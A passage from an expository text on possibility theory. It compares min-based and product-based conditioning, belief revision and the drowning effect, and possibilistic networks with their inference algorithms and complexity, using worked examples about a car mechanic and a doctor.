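In probability theory the rule comes from the equation P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B). Possibility theory uses the same equation with one of two operations:

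- min-based: Π(A and B) = min(Π(A given B), Π(B))
- product-based: Π(A and B) = Π(A given B) × Π(B)

Here B is "the battery is sound", which on her list means "starter or fuel" and has possibility 0.6. In the product version, the fuel's new degree times 0.6 must equal 0.3, so it is 0.5, and the starter's is 0.6/0.6 = 1. In general, she divides each remaining degree by the highest of them.

With the minimum, the fuel's new degree x must satisfy min(x, 0.6) = 0.3, so x is 0.3. For the starter, min(x, 0.6) = 0.6 holds for every x from 0.6 to 1. Dubois and Prade (2013) take the largest solution in *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting*, a paper from 1996, again following the principle of minimal specificity. She therefore raises the best surviving state to 1 and leaves the rest alone. Here she has no choice, because some state must have degree 1 and the fuel can't.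 If the starter and the fuel had tied at 0.6, raising only one of them to 1 would also have solved the equation, but the largest solution raises both.

| | Battery | Starter | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| possibility before | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| after, min-based | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| after, product-based | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| probability before | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| after, by Bayes' rule | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

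Bayes' rule keeps the ratio between the two surviving probabilities at 3 to 1, and product-based conditioning keeps the ratio between the two degrees at 2 to 1. Minimum-based conditioning keeps only their order, which suits an ordinal scale. If the degrees are read as likelihoods, the product is exactly right, because the clicking rates of the two remaining causes, 30% and 15%, are also in a ratio of 2 to 1. Spohn's ranks behave like the product, since he conditions by subtracting the rank of the evidence.

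*Possibilistic Conditioning and Propagation* (2013) compares three candidate rules by whether they support a notion of independent beliefs, and only the product does. The minimum can let evidence about one thing change the degree of something unrelated. Suppose a second car, unrelated to the first, has degree 1 for a dead battery and 0.8 for a bad starter. Under the minimum, "bad starter in both cars" has degree min(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6, the same as "bad starter in the first car, dead battery in the second". If the mechanic learns that the first car has a bad starter, both combinations rise to 1, so her degree for a bad starter in the second car rises from 0.8 to 1. With the product, it stays at 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. The difference matters more when a model links many variables.

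### What the bounds allow

If the degrees are upper bounds on probabilities, neither rule's answer follows from them. The direct approach is to condition every distribution in the credal set and find the range of the results, as Fagin and Halpern (2013) do for belief functions in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*. One distribution in the mechanic's set gives the battery 0.7, the starter 0 and the fuel 0.3. Once she rules out the battery, the fuel has probability 1. Another gives the battery 0.4, the starter 0.6 and the fuel 0, so the fuel stays at 0. The distributions between these two give the fuel every probability from 0 to 1.

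Before the test, she could say that a fuel problem had a probability of at most 0.3, but afterwards she can say nothing about that probability. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures*, call this kind of result "oblivion rather than learning". The result is still correct, because there could be a garage where starters never fail, 70% of these cars have dead batteries and 30% have fuel problems. All her bounds hold there, and a mechanic who reported 0.5 as the new upper bound for fuel would be badly wrong.

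Adding the news as one more bound also fails, because it contradicts the bounds she already has. If the battery has probability 0, the other two probabilities must sum to 1, but she has capped their sum at 0.6. Dubois and Prade distinguish "focusing", which applies general knowledge to a particular case, from "revision", which changes the general knowledge. Her bounds describe cars in general and the meter reading concerns only this one, so she should use focusing.

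The product's 0.5 needs an extra assumption, which is easiest to see in Shafer's theory. There her weights are 0.4 on the battery, 0.3 on "battery or starter" and 0.3 on all three causes. When the battery is ruled out, she moves each weight to whatever is left of its set. Nothing is left of the first set, so she drops the 0.4. One 0.3 moves to the starter alone and the other to "starter or fuel". Rescaling these two weights gives 0.5 each, so the starter is fully possible and the fuel is possible to degree 0.5.

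The product rule now counts evidence for "battery or starter" entirely toward the starter. That is reasonable if the evidence came from a test that detects any electrical fault, but not if it came from a test for weak batteries that a bad starter occasionally sets off. Dubois and Prade defend the rule for people who treat the weights as measures of certainty with no unknown probability behind them. That defence is coherent, but it gives up the interpretation of degrees as upper bounds on probabilities. A mechanic who applies the rule to the degrees alone cannot promise that the results still bound frequencies from above.

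### News that she thought nearly impossible

Before the test, the possibility that the battery was sound was 0.6. The highest degree remaining after the test is 0.4 below 1, and this gap measures how much the result conflicts with what she believed. Rescaling erases the gap, so she has to record it separately.

Suppose the meter rules out the starter as well as the battery. The conflict is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Only the fuel is left on the list, so both rules give it possibility 1 and necessity 1, and she becomes certain of the explanation she had found least believable. If she had listed "some other cause" at 0.5, the conflict would be 0.5, the other cause would rise to 1, and the fuel would get 0.3 by the minimum or 0.6 by the product. A large conflict is therefore a good reason to check whether the list is complete before trusting the result.

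Conditioning is undefined when the news had possibility 0, as it is in probability theory for news of probability 0. When the possibility is only slightly above 0, rescaling can erase one source's view. Suppose one colleague is certain that the fault is electrical and gives the battery and the starter 1 each and the fuel 0. Another thinks it is almost surely the fuel and gives the battery and the starter 0.01 each. Combining their views by minimum or by product leaves 0.01 for the battery, 0.01 for the starter and 0 for the fuel, which rescales to 1, 1 and 0. The fault is now certainly electrical, and nothing in the result reflects the second colleague's view. Dubois and Prade describe the same behaviour in Shafer's rule for combining evidence. Probabilities have the same weakness whenever someone assigns a zero, so the problem comes mostly from the zeros. But the conflict of 0.99, which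 is 1 minus the highest combined degree before rescaling, is a sign that one of the colleagues is probably mistaken.

### Evidence that is itself uncertain

If the meter is unreliable, its reading may make the mechanic certain only to degree 0.8 that the battery is sound. She conditions on "sound" as before, but then gives a battery fault a possibility of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 instead of 0. A starter fault has possibility 1, and a fuel fault has 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the conditioning rule.

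This is the counterpart of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for probabilities, which averages the results of conditioning on "sound" and on "not sound". With a probability of 0.8 that the battery is sound, the second mechanic gets 0.2 for the battery, 0.6 for the starter and 0.2 for the fuel. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013), which carries Jeffrey's rule over to ranks, states that the rule assumes the observation changes her belief about the battery but not her beliefs about everything else given the battery's condition. The assumption would fail if the reading also suggested a short in the starter circuit.

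Uncertain evidence can also mean two different things, and Dubois and Prade's 1996 paper has a formula for each. Suppose the mechanic is certain to degree 0.7 that the fuel system is fine, and a colleague says he is certain of it to degree 0.2. If she treats his figure as a constraint on her new beliefs, she must raise the possibility of a fuel fault from 0.3 to 0.8, so his mild confirmation makes her much less certain that the system is fine. If she treats it as another unreliable clue, the possibility stays at 0.3 with the minimum and falls to 0.24 with the product.

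Reading the colleague's statement as a constraint makes sense when he has already taken into account everything she knows and she defers to his overall verdict. If he then gives a degree for every cause, his distribution replaces hers. Reading it as a clue makes sense when he has only glanced at the fuel gauge. Probability theory has the same ambiguity, and a program that receives only a claim and a number can't resolve it, so someone has to record whether the number was meant as a constraint or a clue.

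### Ten weak reports

The two rules differ most when evidence accumulates. Suppose the mechanic collects ten clues, each fully compatible with a dead battery and half as compatible with a bad starter. The starter's degree stays at 0.5 after every clue under the minimum rule, but under the product rule it halves each time and is about 0.001 after the tenth.

If the clues are independent and 0.5 is a relative likelihood, multiplying the degrees is right. Ten clues that each favour the battery by 2 to 1 together favour it by 1,024 to 1, so someone who was undecided at first should give the starter a probability of about 0.001. Taking the minimum instead discards nearly all of that evidence. *Deriving And Combining Continuous Possibility Functions in the Framework of Evidential Reasoning* (2013) justifies multiplying the results of independent measurements.

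The usual reply is that the reports may share a source. If ten mechanics all repeat the same post from a car forum, they provide only one clue, and 0.5 is the correct degree. The product would make the starter's degree of possibility about 500 times too low. *A principled analysis of merging operations in possibilistic logic* (Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues, 2013) therefore distinguishes operations that ignore repetition, such as the minimum, from "reinforcement" operations that count it as confirmation, such as the product. It recommends the first kind when sources are not independent.

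With the minimum, reports with different content can still combine to support a conclusion. If one report lowers the fuel to 0.3 and another lowers the starter to 0.4, the battery ends up with necessity 0.6, although neither report alone supported it. But the minimum ignores how many clues favour each cause. If nine clues favour the battery and one favours the starter, each cause has a lowest degree of 0.5, and rescaling leaves them tied at 1. With the product, the battery has 1 and the starter about 0.004. The tie is sensible only if the nine clues are copies of one another.

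The minimum is not always the cautious choice either, because it protects against counting repeated evidence twice but not against every form of dependence. Suppose two clues each occur with 50% of dead batteries and 25% of bad starters, so that each favours the battery by 2 to 1. If they occur together in only 5% of dead batteries, but with a bad starter neither clue occurs without the other, seeing both favours the starter by 5 to 1 (25% against 5%). The minimum would still leave the starter at 0.5.

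Some degrees come with a frequency guarantee that the true answer gets a degree of α or less at most a fraction α of the time. Cella (2026), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion*, points out that the standard ways of combining distributions do not in general preserve this guarantee. If ten independent studies each just satisfy it, the chance that the minimum of their degrees for the true answer is 0.05 or less is about 40%, and for the product it is over 99%. Cella instead uses the combined value only to rank the candidate answers, then works out how often the true answer would rank so low. Applied to the product of ten degrees of 0.5, this gives about 0.84 instead of 0.001. A true answer gets 0.5 or less in half of all such studies, so ten results of 0.5 are no evidence against it. Ten relative likelihoods of 0.5 would be strong evidence against it, so an analyst has to know which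 kind of number she has before combining them.

### Which belief to give up

New evidence often contradicts a set of beliefs without showing which one is wrong. Before the test, the mechanic believed to degree 0.4 that the starter was fine and to degree 0.7 that the fuel system was fine. When the battery turns out to be sound, she can't keep both beliefs, so she drops the less certain one and concludes that the starter is to blame.

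Gärdenfors's theory of belief revision ranks beliefs by how reluctant a person is to give them up, an ordering called epistemic entrenchment. Dubois and Prade show that this ordering is a necessity measure without the numbers. The mechanic's revised beliefs are the claims with positive necessity after conditioning, and they satisfy Gärdenfors's postulates for rational revision under both conditioning rules.

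If she starts from one distribution and her news is certain, the minimum and product rules always lead her to accept the same claims, because both remove the states that the news excludes and keep the others in the same order. The degrees still differ. For example, "the fuel system is fine" ends at 0.7 by the minimum and 0.5 by the product. The choice of rule affects what she accepts only when she combines separate pieces of information or handles uncertain news.

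Gärdenfors's theory revises a plain set of beliefs, whereas possibilistic conditioning also produces a new ordering of the possibilities, so someone diagnosing a car can revise again when more evidence arrives. If the car itself changes between tests, she also needs a model of the change. She can't condition first on the battery being sound and then on its being dead, because the first step lowers the possibility of "dead" to 0, and conditioning can't raise it again. That is a reason to treat even good meters as slightly uncertain.

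### Rules with exceptions

Conditioning also handles rules of thumb. "Birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly" are all sensible, but in classical logic they imply that there are no penguins. Dubois and Prade instead interpret "birds fly" to mean that a bird that flies is more possible than one that doesn't. Equivalently, "it flies" has positive necessity given "it is a bird". The three rules are then consistent.

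The rules themselves determine the ranking, by a procedure due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For each rule, one asks whether anything could be an example of it without breaking another rule. A flying sparrow is such an example for "birds fly". There is none for "penguins don't fly", because every flightless penguin breaks either "birds fly" or "penguins are birds". The two rules about penguins therefore go into a higher layer, with a higher certainty. With 0.4 for the lower layer and 0.7 for the upper one, each state gets 1 minus the certainty of the strongest rule it breaks:

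| State | Strongest rule broken | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| flying bird, not a penguin | none | 1 |
| flightless bird, not a penguin | birds fly | 0.6 |
| flightless penguin | birds fly | 0.6 |
| flying penguin | penguins don't fly | 0.3 |

Someone who learns only that Tweety is a bird concludes with necessity 0.4 that Tweety flies. If she then learns that Tweety is a penguin, she raises the possibility that Tweety is a flightless penguin to 1, leaves the possibility that Tweety is a flying penguin at 0.3, and concludes with necessity 0.7 that Tweety does not fly.

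Conditional probabilities can also express exceptions, for example that at least 90% of birds fly but at least 90% of penguins don't. With these figures, the probability that a red bird flies could still be anything from 0 to 1 unless we assume that colour doesn't matter. The ranking includes that assumption. No rule mentions red, so a red flying bird has degree 1 and a red flightless one has degree 0.6. The assumption is convenient but could be wrong. Big-stepped probability distributions can give the same conclusions.

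### The drowning effect

A serious flaw of this method is that it can discard beliefs unrelated to the evidence. Suppose a mechanic believes "the battery is sound" to degree 0.7 and, separately, "the tyres are fine" to degree 0.4, then learns that the battery is dead. Combining these beliefs with the minimum gives a car with a dead battery possibility 0.3 whether its tyres are good or bad, because only the strongest broken belief counts. After conditioning, both cases have possibility 1, so she no longer has any opinion about the tyres.

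Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues named this the "drowning effect" in *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*. The effect can be stated exactly in possibilistic logic, where each formula carries a lower bound on its necessity. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Inconsistency Management from the Standpoint of Possibilistic Logic*, define the inconsistency level as the highest certainty at which a contradiction follows, which equals the conflict measured earlier. Every formula at or below that level is lost unless more certain formulas imply it, even if it plays no part in the contradiction. Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues see the effect as a milder version of a problem in classical logic, where a contradiction implies everything.

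The same problem arises with penguins. Suppose the lower layer also contains the rule "birds have wings". A penguin already breaks "birds fly", which lowers its possibility to 0.6, and breaking a second rule of the same certainty doesn't lower it further. Penguins with and without wings are therefore equally possible, so the system can't conclude that penguins have wings.

Multiplying degrees helps in simple cases but not in all. If the mechanic multiplies the degrees for her two unrelated beliefs, a dead battery with bad tyres gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Conditioning on the dead battery raises this to 0.6, so "the tyres are fine" keeps its necessity of 0.4. Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues give an example where multiplying fails. Two sources contradict each other on several points but agree, at certainty 0.1, on one harmless statement. Multiplying their distributions raises the statement's certainty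 to 0.19, but the conflict is higher, at 0.75, so the statement is still drowned.

The more thorough repairs work with the separate beliefs instead of the distribution. After learning that the battery is dead, the mechanic removes only beliefs that take part in the contradiction, so "the tyres are fine" stays. When there are several ways to restore consistency, Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues offer two policies. One builds sets of beliefs, starting with the most certain and adding others until no more fit without contradiction, and accepts only what follows from every resulting set. The other does the same but, at each level of certainty, prefers the sets that keep the most beliefs. Suppose that, of three equally certain beliefs, two each imply that the battery is good and the third implies that it is bad. The first policy supports neither conclusion, while the second supports the conclusion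 that the battery is good.

Both policies avoid drowning. Counting also preserves "rational monotony", the principle that a conclusion should survive unsurprising news, while the more cautious policy violates even a weak form of it. Counting makes the number of beliefs at a level matter, which it did not under the maximum and minimum.

Dubois and Prade's 2015 paper instead gives each formula two numbers, the strongest consistent support for it and the strongest for its negation. In one version, a conclusion is acceptable if it has an argument in which the weakest support for any formula used exceeds the strongest support against any formula used. The set of acceptable conclusions is always consistent. The tyres meet this condition, with 0.4 for and 0 against. *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020) introduces system W, which compares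 states by which rules they break, not only by the most certain rule broken. A wingless penguin breaks one more rule than a winged one, so system W concludes that penguins usually have wings.

Dubois and Prade warned in 1994 that the repairs available then took more computation and that each gave counterintuitive results in some cases. Those repairs also depend on how the beliefs are written down. If the mechanic enters "the battery is sound" and "the tyres are fine" as two statements at 0.4, she keeps her belief about the tyres when the battery turns out to be dead. If she enters "the battery is sound and the tyres are fine" as one statement at 0.4, the possibility distribution is the same, but the repair removes the whole statement, so she loses her belief about the tyres too.

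## How does a network of variables store and compute such beliefs?

A mechanic can assign a degree of possibility to each of three possible faults. A doctor tracking one disease and twenty symptoms, each present or absent, faces about two million combinations, too many to grade one by one. Bayesian networks avoid this problem for probabilities by recording how each variable depends on a few others and computing the probability of any combination from those dependencies. Possibilistic networks do the same with degrees of possibility.

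### Graph, tables and chain rule

A possibilistic network is a directed graph without cycles, in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a variable to one that it influences. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents. Each node has a table that gives a degree of possibility to each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. For each combination, at least one value must have degree 1, whereas in a Bayesian network the entries must sum to 1.

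To find the degree of a complete state, one looks up one entry in each table and combines them. This is the chain rule, and it comes in two versions because conditioning does. For a disease D that influences a fever F and a test result T, the two versions are

- min-based: π(D, F, T) = min(Π(D), Π(F given D), Π(T given D))
- product-based: π(D, F, T) = Π(D) × Π(F given D) × Π(T given D)

At least one complete state always has degree 1, because one can go through the variables, parents first, and pick a value for each that has degree 1 given its parents' values. The doctor's network with twenty symptoms needs 2 entries for the disease and 4 for each symptom, 82 in all.

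### A disease, a fever and a test

Suppose the doctor gives the disease a possibility of 0.4 and its absence a possibility of 1. Her other two tables are:

| | Fever | No fever | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| given disease | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| given no disease | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

The chain rules turn these ten entries into degrees for all eight states:

| State | Min-based | Product-based |
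|---|---|---|
| disease, fever, positive | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| disease, fever, negative | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| disease, no fever, positive | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| disease, no fever, negative | 0.2 | 0.048 |
| no disease, fever, positive | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| no disease, fever, negative | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| no disease, no fever, positive | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| no disease, no fever, negative | 1 | 1 |

Now a patient comes in with a fever. Among the states that include a fever, the most possible one with the disease has degree 0.4 and the most possible one without it has degree 0.6. Conditioning raises the 0.6 to 1. Minimum-based conditioning leaves the disease at 0.4, so N(no disease) = 0.6. Product-based conditioning raises the disease to 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so N(no disease) = 0.33.

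But N(no disease) was already 0.6 before the doctor took the patient's temperature, so under the minimum the fever has changed nothing. The fever lowered the possibility of "no disease" from 1 to 0.6, which is still above the 0.4 for disease, so conditioning raised it back to 1.

Then the test comes back positive. The best state with the disease still has possibility 0.4, and the best one without it has 0.3 by the minimum and 0.18 by the product. The disease is now the leading explanation, with N(D) = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 by the minimum and 1 − 0.18/0.4 = 0.55 by the product. The min-based figure is higher even though the fever adds nothing to it, since the test alone would also have given 0.7. With the product, the test alone gives 0.25 and the fever adds the rest. The two figures are not on a common scale, so the higher one does not mean that the minimum makes the doctor more certain.

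A Bayesian network can be set up with the same ratios. Suppose the odds of the disease are 0.4 to 1, fever occurs in 50% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without, and the test is positive in 90% and 27% of them, respectively. After a fever and a positive test, the odds are 0.4 to 0.18, the same ratio as in the product-based network, and the probability of the disease is 0.69. The two networks start to differ when a variable between the evidence and the question is unknown, because the Bayesian network sums over its values while the possibilistic one takes the maximum.

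If the doctor has no idea how common the disease is, she can give both of its values a possibility of 1. Fever and a positive test then give N(D) = 0.7 with the minimum and 0.82 with the product. A Bayesian network would need a prior probability for the disease. Doing without one is convenient when nobody knows how common the disease is, but ignoring a known rate is dangerous, because a disease that affects one patient in ten thousand would get the same 0.82.

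### What a missing arrow means

The graph has no arrow between fever and test because the doctor considers them unrelated once she knows whether the patient has the disease. In probability theory, A and B are unrelated if learning B leaves the probability of A unchanged or, equivalently, if the probability of "A and B" is the product of their separate probabilities. The corresponding conditions are also equivalent in product-based possibility theory as long as no degree is 0, but they are not equivalent in the version that uses the minimum.

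The weaker form of independence, which Zadeh introduced, is called non-interactivity. Two variables A and B don't interact if Π(A and B) = min(Π(A), Π(B)) for all their values, a condition that is symmetric. The stronger form is irrelevance, in which learning the value of B leaves the possibility of every value of A unchanged. Irrelevance is not symmetric, as the disease network shows. Whether or not the doctor finds a fever, the possibility of disease stays at 0.4 and that of no disease at 1, so fever is irrelevant to the disease. But if she learns that the patient has the disease, the possibility of fever rises from 0.6 to 1, so the disease is relevant to fever.

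*Conditional independence in possibility theory* (Fonck, 2013) requires irrelevance in both directions, which is very demanding under the minimum. Its conditions imply that, when nothing else is known, two variables can be independent only if one of them has degree 1 for every value. If each has some value with a degree below 1, learning the less possible of those two values raises the other's degree to 1 (if they tie, learning either one raises the other's to 1). This happened with the two unrelated cars, where news about one starter changed the mechanic's view of the other.

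A min-based network guarantees only non-interactivity, which is weaker than irrelevance. Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues (2002) prove in *On the transformation between possibilistic logic bases and possibilistic causal networks* that a variable doesn't interact with its non-descendants once its parents are known. They also show that irrelevance can fail even between two unconnected nodes.

A variable can be non-interactive with each of two others, given the remaining one, and still interact with the two taken together. Suppose three thermometers should agree, and each shows "high" or "normal". Full agreement has degree 1 and any disagreement 0.5. The first and second don't interact once the third reading is known, and the first and third don't interact once the second is known. But the first does interact with the other two together, because if they both show "high", a "normal" on the first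 has degree 0.5, not 1. With positive probabilities, the first would have to be independent of the other two. Fonck points out that non-interactivity therefore does not determine a unique network, whereas two-way irrelevance does. When degrees are combined with the product and none is zero, Fonck finds that the two notions coincide and behave much as independence does in probability.

### The entry that comes back as 1

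The doctor drew an arrow from disease to fever, but the two don't interact in the min-based joint distribution, so some of the information she entered has been lost. The possibility of each combination is just the minimum of the separate possibilities for disease and fever, which gives 0.4 for the disease with or without fever, 0.6 for fever without the disease, and 1 for neither.

The network stores 0.6 as the possibility of no fever given the disease. The chain rule gives "disease and no fever" the degree min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4, which is also the possibility of the disease itself. Conditioning on the disease therefore gives "no fever" a possibility of 1 instead of the stored 0.6. The doctor believed to degree 0.4 that the disease brings a fever, but the network now gives that belief degree 0.

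Benferhat and colleagues prove that when the entries of a min-based network are recomputed from the joint distribution, each one either stays the same or becomes 1. An entry below 1 becomes 1 if it is at least as high as the possibility of its context. The doctor's 0.2 for "negative test given disease" stays the same because it is below 0.4, the possibility of disease. In a product-based network, every entry stays the same. In this example, dividing the joint degree of 0.24 by 0.4 gives the original 0.6.

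The ordinal scale causes this. A min-based conditional degree below 1 has to equal the degree of some joint event, and no joint event involving the disease can have a higher degree than the disease itself, so 0.6 was never a valid entry there. Benferhat and colleagues call a network coherent if all its entries can be recovered from the joint distribution. To write a coherent network, the doctor must know how implausible a condition is before she can grade what follows from it. This affects rare conditions most, and medical textbooks consist largely of statements about what to expect given a rare condition. In a Bayesian or product-based network, she can fill in each table separately.

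### Passing messages

Listing all the states is practical for three variables but not for fifty, so the standard alternative is to send messages along the arrows. For each value of the receiving node, a message gives the highest degree of possibility that the part of the network behind the sender allows.

For a patient with a fever and a positive test, this takes four steps with the minimum:

1. The fever node sends 1 for "disease" and 0.6 for "no disease".
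2. The test node sends 1 and 0.3.
3. The disease node takes the minimum of these and its own 0.4 and 1, which gives 0.4 and 0.3.
4. Conditioning raises the 0.4 to 1, so N(D) = 0.7.

If the doctor hasn't done the test, the test node sends the disease node the higher of the degrees for "positive" and "negative". This is 1 for both values of the disease, so the message has no effect. Messages also travel down the arrows. When only the fever has been observed, the disease node sends the test node 0.4 and 0.6. A positive test then has degree max(min(0.4, 1), min(0.6, 0.3)) = 0.4, and a negative one has max(min(0.4, 0.2), min(0.6, 1)) = 0.6, which is then raised to 1.

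The method works because min(a, max(b, c)) = max(min(a, b), min(a, c)), so each node can take its maximum early and pass on only the result. Multiplication also distributes over both the maximum and addition, which is why Bayesian networks use the same scheme. Ajroud notes in *An Approximate Algorithm for Min-Based Possibilistic Networks* that the time needed is proportional to the number of nodes if the graph has no loops.

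This method becomes unreliable when the network contains loops. Suppose both fever and a positive test make a hospital admission more likely. The disease then influences admission by two routes, and messages along one route are computed without regard to the values assumed along the other. The usual exact remedy merges variables into clusters until the clusters form a tree, called a junction tree, and then passes messages between clusters, but a cluster of twenty yes/no variables needs a table with about a million entries.

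Ben Amor, Benferhat and Mellouli (2003), in *Anytime propagation algorithm for min-based possibilistic graphs*, keep the original graph instead of building a junction tree. Their algorithm repeatedly runs local "stabilization" procedures, which adjust the distribution at each node to agree with those of its parents. In the disease network, the disease node starts with 0.4 and 1, while the fever table, given that the patient has a fever, allows 1 and 0.6. Taking the lower value in each position gives 0.4 and 0.6, which both nodes adopt. The test node allows 1 and 0.3, which lowers the pair to 0.4 and 0.3, and the fever node then adopts these values too. Nothing changes after that, and 0.4 and 0.3 are the exact values.

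This works because repeated reports don't change a minimum, so a node can receive the same information any number of times. With the product, evidence that arrives by two routes would count twice.

In a network with loops, neighbouring variables can agree with each other and still have the wrong degrees. For example, three siblings each carry one of two gene variants, and tests report that each pair of siblings differs. Each report has degree 1 if the pair really differs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Each report is plausible on its own, so local comparison leaves every variant at degree 1. But three people can't all differ when there are only two variants, so the best complete state has degree 0.2. Comparing larger groups of variables catches such errors but takes more computation. Before rescaling, the local degrees can be too high but never too low, so a program that stops early still has upper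 limits on the true values. An algorithm that can stop early and still return a usable result is called an "anytime" algorithm.

Ajroud takes a different shortcut and lets the messages circulate around the loops until they stop changing. This is a possibilistic version of "loopy belief propagation", a popular approximation for Bayesian networks. *An Approximate Propagation Algorithm for Product-Based Possibilistic Networks*, by Ajroud, Omri and colleagues, applies the same method to product-based networks. In both versions, the messages may never settle, or may settle on the wrong degrees.

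### Which questions are cheaper than in a Bayesian network

Levray argues in the doctoral thesis *Interval-based possibility theory* that inference is easier in possibilistic networks than in Bayesian ones, although researchers long assumed it was as hard. The thesis compares three questions people ask of possibilistic networks.

| Question | Bayesian network | Possibilistic network |
|---|---|---|
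| Is the degree of this claim above a threshold? | PP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there a complete explanation, covering every unobserved variable, above the threshold? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there a setting of a few chosen variables above the threshold? | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete |

A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. PP covers questions such as whether more than half of all possible cases have some property, which amount to counting. NP^PP combines the two, so the computer must search through candidates and do a count to check each one. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class.

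A single state is enough to prove that a claim has a possibility above 0.35. In the disease network, "positive test" has a possibility above 0.35 because it holds in the state "disease, fever, positive", which has degree 0.4. Checking that degree takes only three table lookups. Proving that a positive test has a *probability* above 0.35 requires adding up the probabilities of all the states in which it holds, and with thirty unobserved yes/no variables there are about a billion of them.

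The third row shows the largest gap. Suppose the doctor wants the best combination of three diseases, whatever the unobserved symptoms may be. A Bayesian network has to sum over the symptoms for each combination and then pick the highest total. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (2011) traces the difficulty to this mixture of counting and optimization. A possibilistic network maximizes over both the symptoms and the diseases, which can be done as a single maximization.

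Levray proves that querying a possibilistic network is NP-hard by building a network that imitates a logical formula. Each variable in the formula becomes a node with degree 1 for both "true" and "false". Further nodes act as "and", "or" and "not" gates, with tables of zeros and ones. The last gate can be true with degree 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so a polynomial-time method for possibilistic networks would also solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Because the tables contain only zeros and ones, the minimum and the product give the same result. *Message Passing and Combinatorial Optimization* (2015) also shows that min-based queries are NP-complete.

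Certainty is harder to prove than possibility. A claim has a necessity above 0.7 only if every state that violates it has a possibility below 0.3. A single state can refute this but cannot prove it, so such questions belong to coNP, the class of problems whose complements are in NP.

Levray also tested whether the lower complexity helps in practice, using credal networks. These are Bayesian networks whose tables hold ranges of probabilities, and computing exact answers from them takes even more work. Levray converted them into possibilistic networks and compared the answers with those of an exact program. On the small networks with one query variable, the exact program kept 79% of the candidate answers on average. One conversion kept 69%, and 97% of those were also in the exact set. Another kept only 36%, all of them in the exact set. Under a stricter criterion, the exact program kept 36%,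 and only 74% of what the second conversion returned was correct. The possibilistic networks were fast, but their accuracy fell as the number of query variables grew, so they are a rather rough approximation to the credal networks when the question concerns several variables at once.

### From tables to logic

A min-based network translates almost word for word into possibilistic logic, as a list of formulas with lower bounds on their necessity. Every table entry below 1 becomes a formula that denies the combination, with a certainty of 1 minus the entry. The disease network becomes five formulas:

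| Entry | Formula | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| disease: 0.4 | no disease | 0.6 |
| fever given no disease: 0.6 | no fever, or disease | 0.4 |
| no fever given disease: 0.6 | fever, or no disease | 0.4 |
| positive given no disease: 0.3 | negative test, or disease | 0.7 |
| negative given disease: 0.2 | positive test, or no disease | 0.8 |

As with the rules about birds, the strongest formula that a state breaks determines its degree, which reproduces the min-based column of the eight-state table. The lost entry is also easy to see in the list, where "fever, or no disease" at 0.4 adds nothing because "no disease" at 0.6 already implies it.

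To answer a question, the doctor adds "fever" and "positive test" as certain facts and goes down the list from the top. The formulas at 0.8 and 0.7 are consistent with the facts, and the one at 0.7 and the positive test together imply the disease. At 0.6, "no disease" contradicts this, so she stops. The disease follows at 0.7, above the level of the contradiction, as it did in the network. Each step is an ordinary consistency test on a set of formulas. A program that halves the range of levels each time needs about log₂ n such tests for n levels of certainty, or about ten for a thousand levels.

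So graphs are less essential in possibility theory than in probability theory, where reasoning directly with weighted formulas is computationally very hard. Benferhat and colleagues think possibilistic networks are appealing mainly because they help people write down what they know, at least when all the variables have two values.

The product-based network needs more formulas, because a state that breaks two of them should be penalized for both. For each pair of formulas from different nodes, with certainties a and b, the translation adds the formula "one or the other" with certainty a + b − ab. Combining "no fever, or disease" (0.4) with "negative test, or disease" (0.7) gives "no fever, or negative test, or disease" at 0.82. A healthy patient with a fever and a positive test breaks this formula and so has possibility 0.18, as the chain rule requires. After dropping redundant formulas,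 the disease network has seven formulas instead of four. In an example with five variables, Benferhat and colleagues get twelve instead of six. The new formulas also introduce new certainty levels, so a product-based network can't be limited to a fixed list of levels. The same translation works for networks of Spohn's ranks, as Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues (2013) point out in *Possibilistic logic bases and possibilistic graphs*.

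Once the beliefs are in logical form, a program can do the slow part of the work in advance. *Compiling Possibilistic Networks* (Ayachi, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2012) turns a min-based network into a circuit of minimum and maximum operations. Each value of each variable has a switch, set to 1 if the evidence allows the value and 0 otherwise. For a patient with a fever and a positive test, the disease branch of the circuit returns min(0.4, 1, 1) = 0.4, the other branch returns min(1, 0.6, 0.3) = 0.3, and the output is the larger value, 0.4. Switching off "disease" lowers the output to 0.3. Because 0.3 is less than 0.4, it is the conditional degree of "no disease". Any question takes two such passes, each in time proportional to the size of the circuit. The hard part is now building the circuit, which can be very large.

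Ayachi and colleagues try three ways to build the circuit. The first two adapt methods for Bayesian networks. The first uses a logical variable for each value and each table entry, which makes 16 for the disease network, while the second needs only one extra variable per distinct degree. The third goes through possibilistic logic and adds one variable per level of certainty, which makes 7. The second and third produce the same number of variables and clauses. On 100 random networks of 10 to 50 nodes, the third gave clearly smaller formulas and circuits than the first. The researchers measured sizes, not running times, and left a comparison with the junction tree for later.

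### From logic back to a network

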